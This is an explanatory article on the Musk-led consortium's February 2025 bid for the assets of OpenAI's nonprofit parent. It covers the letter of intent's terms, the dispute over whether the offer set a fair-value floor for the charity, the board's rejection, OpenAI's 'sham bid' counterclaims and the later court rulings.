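# The Musk-led consortium's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's nonprofit in February 2025

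## What the nonprofit owned and what the consortium offered

On 10 February 2025 Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, and a group of investment firms offered $97.375 billion in cash for the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the charity that controlled the maker of ChatGPT. The charity's board rejected the offer four days later. At the time, OpenAI was planning to end the charity's control of the business, and Musk, a co-founder who ran a competitor, was asking a federal court to block the plan.

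### A charity in control of a company

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit research laboratory. Musk left its board in February 2018. By 2019 the laboratory wanted far more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit to take money from investors. OpenAI (2019) called the new company "capped-profit". Each investor could earn a return up to a limit fixed in advance, which for the first round was 100 times the investment, and everything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could collect at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, the value it created would exceed what it owed investors and employees by orders of magnitude, so on paper the nonprofit was entitled to most of that value.

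The charity's board also ran the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The charity, OpenAI, Inc., had no shareholders for its directors to answer to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* in 2023 that the charity's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. The for-profit's operating agreement likewise gave its duty to the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", in a passage quoted by Not for Private Gain, a coalition of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI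 employees.

Apart from this, the nonprofit owned little. The New York Times reported in *Elon Musk Leads $97.4 Billion Bid to Control OpenAI* (2025) that the nonprofit had two employees and $22 million in cash and other assets, while OpenAI as a whole employed more than 2,000 people. Nearly all of the nonprofit's value lay in its legal power to direct the for-profit and its claim on profits above the caps, and nobody had yet put a price on either.

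### The plan to end that control

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) published a plan to turn the for-profit into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would "run and control" OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would swap its interest in the for-profit for ordinary shares in the PBC, at a "fair valuation" from independent financial advisors. It would also hire staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

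People generally called this a conversion to for-profit status. OpenAI (2025) objected to the word "conversion" in a court filing against Musk, arguing that the charity would continue to exist and be very well funded. That is true, but the charity would no longer have controlled the business.

Investors wanted the change because the old arrangement limited their gains and ranked their interests below the mission. OpenAI said that investors at the scale it now needed "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It added that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of its funders. OpenAI also cited recruitment in its court filing, saying that every significant competitor could offer staff ordinary equity, while its own capped interests were less familiar.

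OpenAI had also agreed with investors to restructure as part of a $6.6 billion funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Consortium led by Elon Musk makes $97.4B offer for OpenAI* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) reports that investors could have their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. OpenAI's filing broadly confirms this. Investors in its recent rounds had insisted on terms that would release them from some funding commitments, or let them redeem their money with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure.

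OpenAI could not settle the matter with its investors alone, because two state attorneys general enforce the public duties attached to charitable property. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024. That month she wrote to OpenAI's lawyers that charitable assets should not pass to private interests "without due consideration". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had a say because OpenAI is headquartered in California, where his office oversees nonprofits, as Reuters reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

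The attorneys general therefore had to consider both the price the charity would get and the control it would lose. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025) urged them to concentrate on control. It pointed out that they could enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the public, whereas in a public benefit corporation only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and shareholders have a financial interest in profit.

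Musk had sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case in June and sued again in federal court in August, accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose as a nonprofit. In November he asked for an order to block the conversion; Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on 4 February 2025, six days before the bid, and refused the order on 4 March but offered an early trial, Fortune (2025) reported. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

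### Who made the offer

The bid was a four-page letter of intent. Marc Toberoff (2025), Musk's lawyer in the lawsuit, emailed it to OpenAI's ten directors "on behalf of a consortium of investors", which he defined as the "Buyer". Its terms became public when OpenAI's lawyers filed it in court two days later.

Toberoff named seven bidders. The first was X.AI Corp., Musk's company, which makes the Grok chatbot. The other six were investment businesses:

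- Baron Capital Group, the firm of the investor Ron Baron
- Valor Management, which the press knows as Valor Equity Partners
- Atreides Management
- Vy Fund III, a fund of Vy Capital
- Emanuel Capital Management, the fund of Ari Emanuel, then chief executive of the talent agency Endeavor
- Eight Partners VC, better known as Joe Lonsdale's venture firm 8VC

The list of names ends with "and others", and OpenAI complained two months later that it still did not know who the others were. It also alleged that the backers were close confederates of Musk, some with large holdings in Tesla, SpaceX and his other companies. The letter does not list how much each bidder would pay.

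Musk's name does not appear in the text of the letter. The letter closes with Toberoff's name, followed by four signature blocks for buyers, with no printed names or titles. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline for $97.4 billion ‘all cash’ OpenAI*, reported that Musk had signed the letter, but that does not match the document.

### What they wanted to buy, and for how much

The consortium proposed to acquire "all assets" of OpenAI, Inc. Toberoff did not itemize them, but OpenAI's corporate structure makes them fairly clear. The purchase would have included the charity's $22 million, its control of the for-profit and its right to profits above the caps. The for-profit would have kept its own property, such as its contracts and computers, under a new controlling owner, and Microsoft and the other investors would have kept their stakes. OpenAI, Inc. would have remained a charity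 with a very large sum of cash, but it would no longer have controlled an AI company.

The consortium was plainly bidding for control of OpenAI's for-profit entities. In Exhibit A, which set out the main terms, the bidders stated that their valuation assumed the accuracy of OpenAI's public statements about the nonprofit's "ownership and complete control" of those entities. If due diligence had found a limit on that control, they would have had a reason to lower their price or withdraw.

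The consortium said it "would expect" to pay "approximately" $97,375,000,000, based on a "limited review of selected financial and other information". Newspapers rounded the figure to $97.4 billion. The consortium anticipated paying the whole amount in cash. The final price would depend on negotiation, and the structure of the deal would depend on tax and other legal questions.

The bidders promised not to make third-party debt financing "a contingency to closing". They could still borrow, but a failure to do so would not have excused them from completing a signed deal. They attached no bank letter or other proof that they had the money.

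### Access, conditions and the deadline

In return, Clause 2 would have given the consortium access, during normal business hours and on reasonable notice, to the nonprofit's "assets, facilities, equipment, books, and records", and to particular staff on request. Exhibit A extended the inquiry to the for-profit entities, where the bidders wanted a complete legal, financial and tax review with an audit, and detailed discussions with management. They also wanted to study OpenAI's financial projections, especially what drove its revenue growth and EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization).

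Buyers of companies routinely ask for all of this. The requests were more awkward here because the first bidder listed competed directly with OpenAI and the letter had no confidentiality clause. In a serious negotiation, the parties would presumably have added one first.

For a sale to go ahead, the results of due diligence then had to satisfy the consortium "in its sole discretion". Both sides had to negotiate and sign a full contract (the "Definitive Agreement") and meet any closing conditions it contained. They also needed "any necessary consents or approvals", which would naturally include those of the attorneys general, though Toberoff did not mention them. The consortium expected to close within 30 days of finishing its due diligence.

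A letter of intent records the main terms on which parties mean to negotiate. It does not normally oblige the bidder to buy, although particular clauses can bind whoever signs. Under clause 1 of the consortium's letter, the parties' rights and obligations in the transaction would be "only as set forth in the Definitive Agreement", so OpenAI's countersignature alone would not have obliged the consortium to pay the $97.375 billion. The consortium could have spent weeks examining the records and then withdrawn, paying only its own fees.

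Signing the letter would have committed OpenAI to more. It would have had to provide the access in clause 2 and, under clause 3, use reasonable efforts to keep running the business in the ordinary course. Both clauses were to apply before any final contract existed. Clause 1 could be read as postponing these duties as well, but clauses 2 and 3 would then have had almost no effect. Clause 4 left each side to pay its own costs. Clause 8 put any dispute under Texas law and in the courts at Austin, although OpenAI and xAI were both headquartered in San Francisco. The letter did not bar OpenAI from seeking other buyers, and neither side would have owed a fee for withdrawing.

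Under clause 7, the letter would lapse on 10 May 2025 if nothing had ended it sooner. Press reports described that date, less exactly, as a deadline for OpenAI's answer. A signed final contract, a written agreement to stop or a written refusal from OpenAI would each have ended the letter early, and only the clause on expenses would then have survived. OpenAI sent its written refusal on 14 February, so on its own terms the letter was in force for four days.

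### What the bidders said they would do with OpenAI

Toberoff issued a public statement alongside the letter. The investors wanted to "reestablish OpenAI as a safety-focused, open-source force for good", according to Law360's *Elon Musk-Led Group Makes $97.4B OpenAI Takeover Bid* (2025). Open-source technology is released for others to use and modify. The investors were also "prepared to consider matching or exceeding higher bids", and Toberoff argued that the charity deserved fair payment for the control its leaders were taking away. *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) cites Toberoff as saying that the consortium also wanted to return OpenAI to its original mission as a nonprofit research lab. Speaking to the Wall Street Journal about a return to openness and safety, Musk said "we will make sure that happens". According to SiliconANGLE, the newspaper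 also reported that OpenAI might merge with xAI if the bid succeeded.

A merger with xAI, a for-profit company, is hard to reconcile with a return to nonprofit research, and six of the seven named bidders aimed to earn returns for investors. Some arrangements might achieve both, such as a new charity controlling the merged company, but the consortium proposed no such arrangement.

As of 10 February, the directors had the price in writing, but the bidders' aims appeared only in a press statement. The letter has no term on open-source release, safety, or keeping any part of the business nonprofit. The bidders also did not promise to preserve the profit caps or the for-profit's duty to put the mission first, and they did not settle which of them would hold control. They could have added such promises to the final contract.

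### "OpenAI", "the nonprofit" or "its assets"

News accounts disagreed about what the consortium had tried to buy. O'Brien, for the Associated Press, described an offer "to buy OpenAI", while SiliconANGLE described an offer for OpenAI's nonprofit parent organization. Mathews wrote of "the operating assets of OpenAI", which mostly belonged to the for-profit. The bid was for the nonprofit's assets, as Fortune (2025) correctly reported when the board refused it. OpenAI read the letter the same way and referred in its reply to an offer for "all the assets of OpenAI, Inc.", as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer*.

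A charity of this kind has no shares, so nobody can buy it as they would a company. On the day of the bid, Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, said "Nonprofits aren't for sale", though he added that Musk and his affiliates could purchase control of the for-profit. The consortium was bidding only for what the charity held. SiliconANGLE compared the bid with the $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money, which was more than three times as high, but that valuation covered the whole business, including the shares of profit that belonged to Microsoft, other investors and employees.

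## The case that the bid set a minimum price for the nonprofit

Within a day of the bid, lawyers and commentators were arguing that OpenAI would have to take the consortium's price into account even if the board rejected the offer. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center for nonprofit law at UCLA, said the offer "sets a floor" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Elon Musk’s OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty*).

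The argument starts from the rule that a charity that gives up assets must receive their fair market value. OpenAI's leaders would have been on both sides of the conversion, so no real bargaining would have set the price. An outside cash offer, by this argument, is good evidence of what the assets are worth, so the nonprofit could not accept less than $97.4 billion for them.

### What fair market value means

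US Treasury regulations on gifts to charity define fair market value as the price at which property would change hands between a willing buyer and a willing seller, both reasonably well informed and neither under pressure to deal. Those regulations govern tax deductions, but courts and appraisers use much the same test for other purposes.

A charity's directors hold its property for a public purpose, so selling it for too little transfers value from the public to the buyer. The lawyer Stephen Diamond said that Musk was exploiting the board's duty "to not undersell the asset", according to Kowatek's *How Musk’s $97.4B bid could gum up OpenAI’s for-profit conversion*. California and Delaware had already signaled that they would check the price. The Markup (2025) reported that California's justice department wrote to OpenAI in December 2024 that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its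 charitable purpose, and asked what they were worth. Delaware's attorney general told the federal court that month that she would review whether the deal passed the state's "entire fairness" test, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. Delaware courts use this test when insiders have a conflict of interest, and it covers how they reached the deal as well as the price.

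The 1990s also offered a precedent. Many nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became for-profit companies, and attorneys general made them put their charitable assets into new grant-making foundations, as Chan Loui recounted in 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, an interview recorded just after the bid. OpenAI objected in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the hospital cases relied on statutes that do not apply to it. That may be right, but OpenAI had itself promised the nonprofit a "fair valuation" in December 2024, so the two sides largely agreed that the nonprofit should receive fair value.

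### Who would have bargained for the charity

A negotiated price is informative when the seller wants it high and the buyer wants it low. Altman ran the company that would issue the shares and sat on the board of the charity that would receive them. The company had good reason to keep the payment small because, as Obsolete pointed out, it could not offer future investors anything it gave the nonprofit.

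Most of the directors were independent by OpenAI's definition, and outside advisors were to set the valuation, so it goes too far to say that the same people were on both sides of the deal. But the definition counted directors as independent if they held no equity in OpenAI, even if they had a stake in companies that did business with it, which Chan Loui called "a big loophole". Even a scrupulous board would have relied on an appraisal, with no competing offer to test it against.

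### Musk's request for an auction

On 7 January 2025, a month before the bid, Toberoff wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to make OpenAI auction the nonprofit's stake, according to Reuters' *Musk asks state AGs to auction off OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring* (2025). In a passage quoted by O'Brien, he argued that the attorneys general had to secure "at least fair market value" for the charity and said he assumed they would arrange competitive bidding to determine that value.

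Toberoff said he was writing on behalf of large AI investors who wanted to bid, according to the Financial Times' *Musk calls on California and Delaware to force auction of OpenAI stake*. A person familiar with OpenAI's thinking told the newspaper that the company had no plans for an auction and that Musk's camp just wanted "more chaos". In the fuller version published by the NZ Herald, one source put the nonprofit's future stake at tens of billions of dollars, and another said its governance powers could be worth billions more.

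Musk's lawyers restated their position on 12 February, after OpenAI filed the letter of intent in court. They called the offer "entirely irrelevant" to Musk's request for an injunction, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Elon Musk’s $97 billion offer for OpenAI’s assets*. They said the offer would matter only if the judge allowed the conversion and the tax authorities and both attorneys general then approved it.

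In the same filing, Musk's lawyers promised that he would withdraw the bid if the board halted the conversion and took the "for sale" sign off the charity's assets. Otherwise, they wrote, the charity must receive "what an arms-length buyer will pay for its assets", as quoted in The Hill's *Musk will drop OpenAI offer if it remains a nonprofit* (2025). An arm's-length buyer has no ties to the seller.

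OpenAI replied that the bid conflicted with Musk's lawsuit, in which he argued that OpenAI's assets should not serve private gain (Tanna, 2025). The filing is still consistent as a legal position, because Musk first demanded that the nonprofit keep its assets and, failing that, that it sell them at a market price. In April, his lawyer repeated that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed unchanged, according to Reuters.

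### The bid against OpenAI's valuations

Before the bid, two press reports cited by Obsolete had put the nonprofit's compensation far lower. The Information reported in October 2024 that the nonprofit would get a stake of at least 25% in the new company, worth $37.5 billion at the time. In late January, the Financial Times reported around $30 billion, though the price was not yet final. The consortium offered about 2.6 times the first amount and 3.2 times the second.

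OpenAI's value was rising quickly, however. Its October 2024 funding round valued the whole company at $157 billion, and by February it was negotiating another round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese firm SoftBank. Chan Loui put the valuation under discussion at $260 billion, while *Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems* (Nolan, 2025) put it at up to $300 billion. The figures differ by the amount of the planned investment, so they probably describe the same deal before and after the new money. The round went ahead at $300 billion, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI becomes world's most valuable private company with $500B valuation*.

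| Valuation of the whole company | The bid as a share of it | Value of a 25% stake | 20–30% control premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $157 billion (October 2024) | 62% | $39 billion | $31–47 billion |
| $260 billion (February 2025, before new money) | 37% | $65 billion | $52–78 billion |
| $300 billion (February 2025, with new money) | 32% | $75 billion | $60–90 billion |

The $260 billion row is probably the fairest comparison, because the consortium was bidding for OpenAI as it stood before SoftBank's investment. At that valuation, a 25% stake was worth $65 billion. Nearly half of the gap between the $37.5 billion reported in October and the $97.4 billion bid therefore came from the rise in OpenAI's valuation, and the nonprofit could have claimed that increase without Musk's bid.

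The last column concerns the control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays, beyond the value of its share of the profits, for the power to direct a company. Obsolete puts the usual premium at 20–30% of a company's value and the maximum at about 70%, which would be $210 billion at a $300 billion valuation. The nonprofit's control included unusual powers, such as its board's power to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, which would end the company's obligation to share its technology with Microsoft.

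If a 25% stake was fair payment for the nonprofit's profit rights alone, and control was worth another 20–30% of the company, the nonprofit's assets would have been worth $71–86 billion at the October valuation, making the bid generous. At a $260 billion valuation, they would have been worth $117–143 billion, making the bid too low. Chan Loui similarly thought that $97.4 billion might be good at the older valuation but did not know "if it's high enough" at $260 billion.

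These calculations are rough. The 25% was presumably meant to pay for everything the nonprofit gave up, including control, so adding a premium counts control twice. The usual premiums also come from companies that owners can run for profit, whereas anyone who controlled OpenAI under its existing rules had to put the mission first. Finally, investors had paid the October price on the understanding that OpenAI would restructure, so the valuation already assumed the change that the parties were trying to price.

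### Whether the offer was good evidence of value

Samuel Brunson, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, told The New York Times that if the bid was legitimate and Musk could probably raise the money, it "starts to look like the fair price of the assets". The article, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *What’s behind Elon Musk’s hostile bid for control of OpenAI*, gives reasons to doubt both conditions. Musk had once tried to back out of buying Twitter. Most of his wealth was in Tesla stock, and investors had last valued xAI, one of the bidders, at no more than $40 billion, less than half the bid.

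Musk's promise to withdraw weakens the argument less than the letter of intent does. The charity would need a fair price only if the conversion went ahead, whereas the letter left the consortium free to inspect OpenAI's books and then withdraw. The commentator Gary Marcus estimated that Musk had more than doubled the cost of freeing the for-profit "at little real cost, since the bid was never going to be accepted". Marcus was arguing that the bid set a floor, but his point also shows why the evidence for one is weak, since a bidder who expects a refusal can name almost any figure.

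The consortium could have answered this by proving it had the money. Chan Loui thought the attorneys general would judge the offer by the evidence Musk produced for it, and Rob Wiblin, her interviewer, said signed commitments from banks would make it hard to dismiss. She added that Musk could raise the same question about OpenAI, which had mentioned only shares in the new company as payment. A foundation cannot make grants with shares it cannot sell, so $97.4 billion in cash may be worth more to it than shares with the same nominal value. But shares in a fast-growing company might soon be worth much more.

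xAI's position as a competitor complicates matters further. A rival might honestly value OpenAI above what other buyers would pay, because it could merge the two businesses or stop competing with the other one. Appraisers generally leave out value that only one particular buyer can obtain, since fair market value assumes an ordinary willing buyer. A rival might also just want to make the conversion expensive. Many observers read the bid that way, according to Axios' *Musk lawyers say he'll drop bid for OpenAI* (2025).

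If several rivals would each have paid extra, though, competition between them would have made that extra part of the market price. Wiblin suggested that Google DeepMind might also bid. But antitrust authorities have the most reason to block the buyers who would pay the most, and Chan Loui expected xAI to face antitrust questions too. An auction could have shown how much of the $97.4 billion came from xAI's special interest, which can't be determined from a single bid.

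### A board that did not want to sell

The directors had no duty to take the highest offer. Nolan explains that a nonprofit board answers to its mission, so OpenAI's board could refuse the bid if it believed that ownership by Musk would harm that mission. David Yosifon, a professor of corporate governance at Santa Clara University, said in an article carried by Kowatek that corporate law gives sitting boards great authority to resist unsolicited takeovers.

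But transferring the same assets to someone else for less raises a different question from refusing to sell to Musk. Chan Loui argued that once OpenAI announced it would compensate the nonprofit for its interest, the board had to consider outside offers. It did not have to accept one, and it could weigh the bidder's credibility and the effect on the mission as well as the money. If the board wanted to pay the nonprofit less, she told Goldman, it would "have to explain why it's not worth that or that they're offering something better".

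This is a duty to give reasons, which is weaker than a legal minimum price. It is still a constraint because, as Nolan notes, California could block the conversion if it found the price too low in light of the bid. If the directors cited the mission in refusing to sell control to Musk for $97.4 billion, they would also have had trouble explaining why the for-profit's shareholders could have it for $30 billion or $40 billion.

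OpenAI gave its fullest answer in May 2025, after announcing that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It was responding to the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked California to act, citing the bid and seeking a proper valuation of the charity's assets. OpenAI said that, with no change in control, the bid "would have no relevance even had that bid been genuine".

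That is a good answer on control, because the nonprofit did not need compensation for something it was keeping. But the nonprofit was still going to exchange its profit rights for shares in the new company, and it needed a fair price for those rights. The bid was of limited help in setting that price, because the consortium had offered a single sum for control and profit rights together and never said how much was for each.

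### The view that no price is enough

Some opponents of the conversion thought the price was irrelevant. Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, filed a brief in December 2024 supporting Musk's attempt to block the conversion. It called control over the development of AGI a "priceless" charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell for any sum, Obsolete reports. Encode relied on OpenAI's own predictions that AGI would be "built exactly once" and might change society so much that money lost its value. On those assumptions, a charity that sold control would give up its one chance to influence the outcome in exchange for money that might soon be worthless.

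In April 2025, ten former OpenAI employees, backed by three Nobel Prize winners and others, raised the same concern in the open letter *Not for Private Gain*. One of the former employees, the policy adviser Page Hedley, told the Associated Press that he worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created".

Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told Obsolete that if AGI came within five years, control of OpenAI could be worth "almost infinite amounts of money", or everyone might be dead. That makes control very hard to price, but it doesn't mean a charity may never sell it.

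Encode's conclusion has firmer support in the law on charitable purposes. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that a charity may change its purpose only if the old one has become illegal, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and that the new purpose must stay as close as possible to the old. OpenAI's best argument was that its purpose had become impracticable because investors would not fund its work while the nonprofit remained in charge. She thought this "a very tough hurdle". If OpenAI could not meet the legal test, even a very high price would not have made the December plan lawful.

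The main weakness of the no-price view is its assumption that the nonprofit could use its control in practice. In November 2023 the board fired Altman but reinstated him within five days, after employees and investors revolted. If the directors could not enforce such a decision, their control was worth less to the mission than Encode supposed, and a large independent endowment might have done more good. Chan Loui called the nonprofit's position "in a way priceless", yet she expected a compromise. She hoped the attorneys general would secure fair market value, enough cash to operate, a board free of the company's oversight and a continuing role as a watchdog over AI developers.

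Encode sided with Musk on the injunction, but its reasoning also counts against the consortium. The nonprofit would have lost its control whether it sold that control to xAI and the other bidders for $97.4 billion or exchanged it for shares.

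## OpenAI's refusal and the dispute over whether the bid was genuine

Sam Altman publicly rejected the bid the day it arrived. He replied on X (formerly Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022) with an offer to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, a tenth of the consortium's price. The next day he told Bloomberg Television that Musk was probably trying to "slow us down" and said he wished Musk would compete by building a better product. Andrew Nussbaum, a lawyer for OpenAI's board, said the bid did not set a value for the nonprofit and that the nonprofit was not for sale.

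The board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February. Its chair, Bret Taylor, repeated that OpenAI was not for sale and called the bid Musk's latest attempt to disrupt his competition. Taylor had also led Twitter's board when Musk bought that company. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer in the lawsuit, sent Toberoff the formal refusal. Musk had promised in a court filing on 12 February to withdraw the bid if the board halted the conversion. Savitt argued that the filing added new conditions and that the "bid" was therefore not a bid at all. He also wrote that the proposal, even as first presented, did not serve OpenAI's mission.

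The letter of intent did not include Musk's promise. But it had never obliged the consortium to buy anything, so the filing did not make the offer much less firm.

Toberoff answered that the refusal was no surprise, because Altman and Taylor had dismissed the offer before the board considered it. Altman had certainly responded before the board did, but OpenAI later said that the board formally reviewed the offer, discussing the letter, commissioning legal and financial analyses and taking briefings from senior employees. OpenAI described this review to show how the bid had burdened it, so it had a reason to make the work sound thorough. Still, Toberoff's complaint concerned two of the ten directors, and their remarks do not show that the other eight had already decided.

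### OpenAI's reasons

Savitt's letter relied mainly on OpenAI's mission, which the board was entitled to put ahead of the price. The bidders' letter had not mentioned the mission, which made this argument easier. In its counterclaims two months later, OpenAI objected more specifically to Musk as an owner. It cited a 2024 study of AI companies' risk management that gave xAI zero out of five. It also noted that in 2017 Musk had demanded majority ownership of a planned for-profit company, control of its board and the role of chief executive. Ilya Sutskever warned him at the time that this structure would let him become a dictator over AGI if he chose to.

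Musk's side had said that the bidders would make OpenAI open and safety-focused again, but they did not promise this in the letter. Toberoff could have made a stronger reply by pointing out that OpenAI's own plan also took control of the business away from the charity. OpenAI said the new public benefit corporation would serve "the exact same mission", but the charity would have lost the power to enforce it.

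OpenAI's statement that it was "not for sale" was harder to defend, because the board did intend to part with the charity's assets, even though it had not put them on the market. Toberoff replied that the directors were selling control to themselves for a fraction of what Musk had offered. "To themselves" is an exaggeration, since the benefit would have gone largely to investors and employees. The disagreement narrowed in May 2025, when OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

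OpenAI also objected that the bidder was a competitor, which mattered most for the access the consortium wanted to OpenAI's records and staff. OpenAI alleged that Musk had used a similar approach in 2023. A few weeks after he quietly incorporated xAI that March, his personal lawyer demanded confidential OpenAI documents, presenting the request as the concern of a former donor and director. According to OpenAI, when it asked for the usual restrictions on how Musk could use the documents, the lawyer said it would "regret this conversation."

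Companies do buy their competitors, and the bid's connection to xAI was public. OpenAI could have let only outside advisors see its most sensitive records. The objection that the bidder was a competitor therefore justified caution about due diligence more than a refusal to talk. It was a stronger reason not to sell, because a merger with xAI would have reduced the small number of companies developing the most advanced AI.

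In a court filing on 12 February, OpenAI accused Musk of contradicting himself by suing to keep the charity's assets from serving private gain while proposing to transfer them to himself and other private investors. Musk's fallback position was that the charity should get a market price if the conversion went ahead. This answers the accusation legally, but it does not explain why a sale to for-profit investors would honor the founding purpose he was suing to protect.

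### The "sham bid" counterclaims

On 9 April 2025 OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI, but not the other bidders. Its first claim was under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices. OpenAI argued that Musk had misled the public into thinking he wanted to buy the assets for $97.375 billion, when he wanted to disrupt a competitor. Its second claim was for tortious interference, which means wrongfully disrupting someone's business relationships, in this case OpenAI's with its investors, employees and customers. OpenAI asked for damages and an order forbidding further interference.

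Some of OpenAI's evidence that the bid was not genuine concerned its timing and publicity. The consortium bid six days after the hearing on Musk's request for an injunction, before the judge had ruled. OpenAI was trying to raise money at the time, and its board was discussing the restructuring with the attorneys general. OpenAI also alleged that Toberoff gave the letter to the Wall Street Journal before it reached the directors. All of this is consistent with either an attempt to cause trouble or a genuine bid, since a real buyer would also have had to act before the charity gave up its assets, and hostile bidders often go to the press to pressure a board.

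The evidence on preparation is more damaging. OpenAI noted that the letter included no proof of financing and questioned how the bidders had arrived at their price. The bidders cited OpenAI's financial "projections", which OpenAI said it had never published or given to them. They might have used figures leaked to journalists, but they did not identify a source.

OpenAI alleged that Ron Baron, whose firm was one of the seven named bidders, had told CNBC that he had done very little work on the bid and had committed only $5 million. The consortium would have needed 19,475 commitments of that size to reach its price. Baron also seemed unsure whether he had committed his own money or his firm's. Other bidders could have promised far more, and Musk could have supplied most of the cash himself, but Baron's account does not suggest that the investors had divided up the cost.

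OpenAI said Baron suggested that the bid's purpose was not to buy the assets but to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall". Discovery is the legal process in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over evidence. If Baron meant that, he was describing a bid designed to help Musk's case. An investor might also use the word loosely to mean due diligence, which any buyer needs. The quoted phrases are Baron's, but the claim that the purpose was not to buy the assets is OpenAI's paraphrase, made while it was suing Musk.

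OpenAI also alleged that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward*. This is weak evidence because the consortium offered $97.375 billion, which has the digits 974 only when rounded.

OpenAI's allegations confuse why the consortium bid with whether it would have paid. A bidder can hope mainly to obstruct a competitor and still be willing to buy if the competitor accepts. The timing and publicity are evidence that the consortium wanted to disrupt OpenAI, while the missing financing and Baron's small commitment give reason to doubt that the money was ready. But it is quite plausible that Musk would have taken control in 2025 if the board had agreed, since by OpenAI's own account he sought control of its planned for-profit in 2017 and then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla.

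Both sides thought an outside bid could make the conversion more expensive. OpenAI considered this interference and complained that Musk was artificially raising the nonprofit's minimum value. Musk's lawyers had wanted outside bids to keep the price from being too low, which Musk saw as protecting the charity. OpenAI's complaint is hard to reconcile with Nussbaum's statement that the bid set no value, unless investors or regulators might give weight to a number that OpenAI thought meaningless.

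### What happened to the counterclaims

According to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*, Musk asked the judge to dismiss the counterclaims, arguing that they were based on activity protected by the First Amendment, including his warnings to the attorneys general and the offer itself. The constitutional right to petition the government can protect people who lobby officials, even when they hope to harm a competitor.

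On 12 August 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims (BNN Bloomberg, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*, 2025). Both counterclaims survived, including the allegation that Musk had interfered with OpenAI's business by publicizing the letter of intent (Swift, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*, 2025). California's litigation privilege protects many statements made in connection with a lawsuit. The judge found that Musk's dealings with the media about the bid were too far removed from courtroom advocacy to qualify (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*, 2025).

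On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Gonzalez Rogers did not find that the bid was a sham. OpenAI still had to prove its allegations. The jury did not decide the counterclaims in 2026, and their status is unclear.

### The bid as evidence at trial

Musk's own claims went to trial in April 2026. By then he had dropped his fraud claims, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment for the jury, according to Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026). He had also asked the judge to exclude evidence about the February 2025 bid, xAI's business and its chatbot Grok, arguing that it was irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial.

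The judge granted Musk's motion in part and denied it in part on 25 March 2026, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She wrote that Musk's involvement in xAI was "highly relevant" because his credibility and possible financial incentives were at issue. She would not allow a "mini-trial" about xAI and the details of its articles of incorporation, but she declined to exclude the 14 exhibits attached to the motion on the grounds Musk had given. She did not rule separately on the bid. OpenAI could therefore try to use the bid to question Musk's motives, although the jury would not be deciding whether it was genuine.

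Savitt cross-examined Musk on 30 April and had him confirm that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and xAI were for-profit businesses and that xAI had not open-sourced its latest models. He then brought out that Musk and several for-profit investors had tried to buy OpenAI's assets. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported the implication that Musk would have run those assets for profit too. When Savitt asked why Musk had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI, Musk replied that he had, by creating OpenAI.

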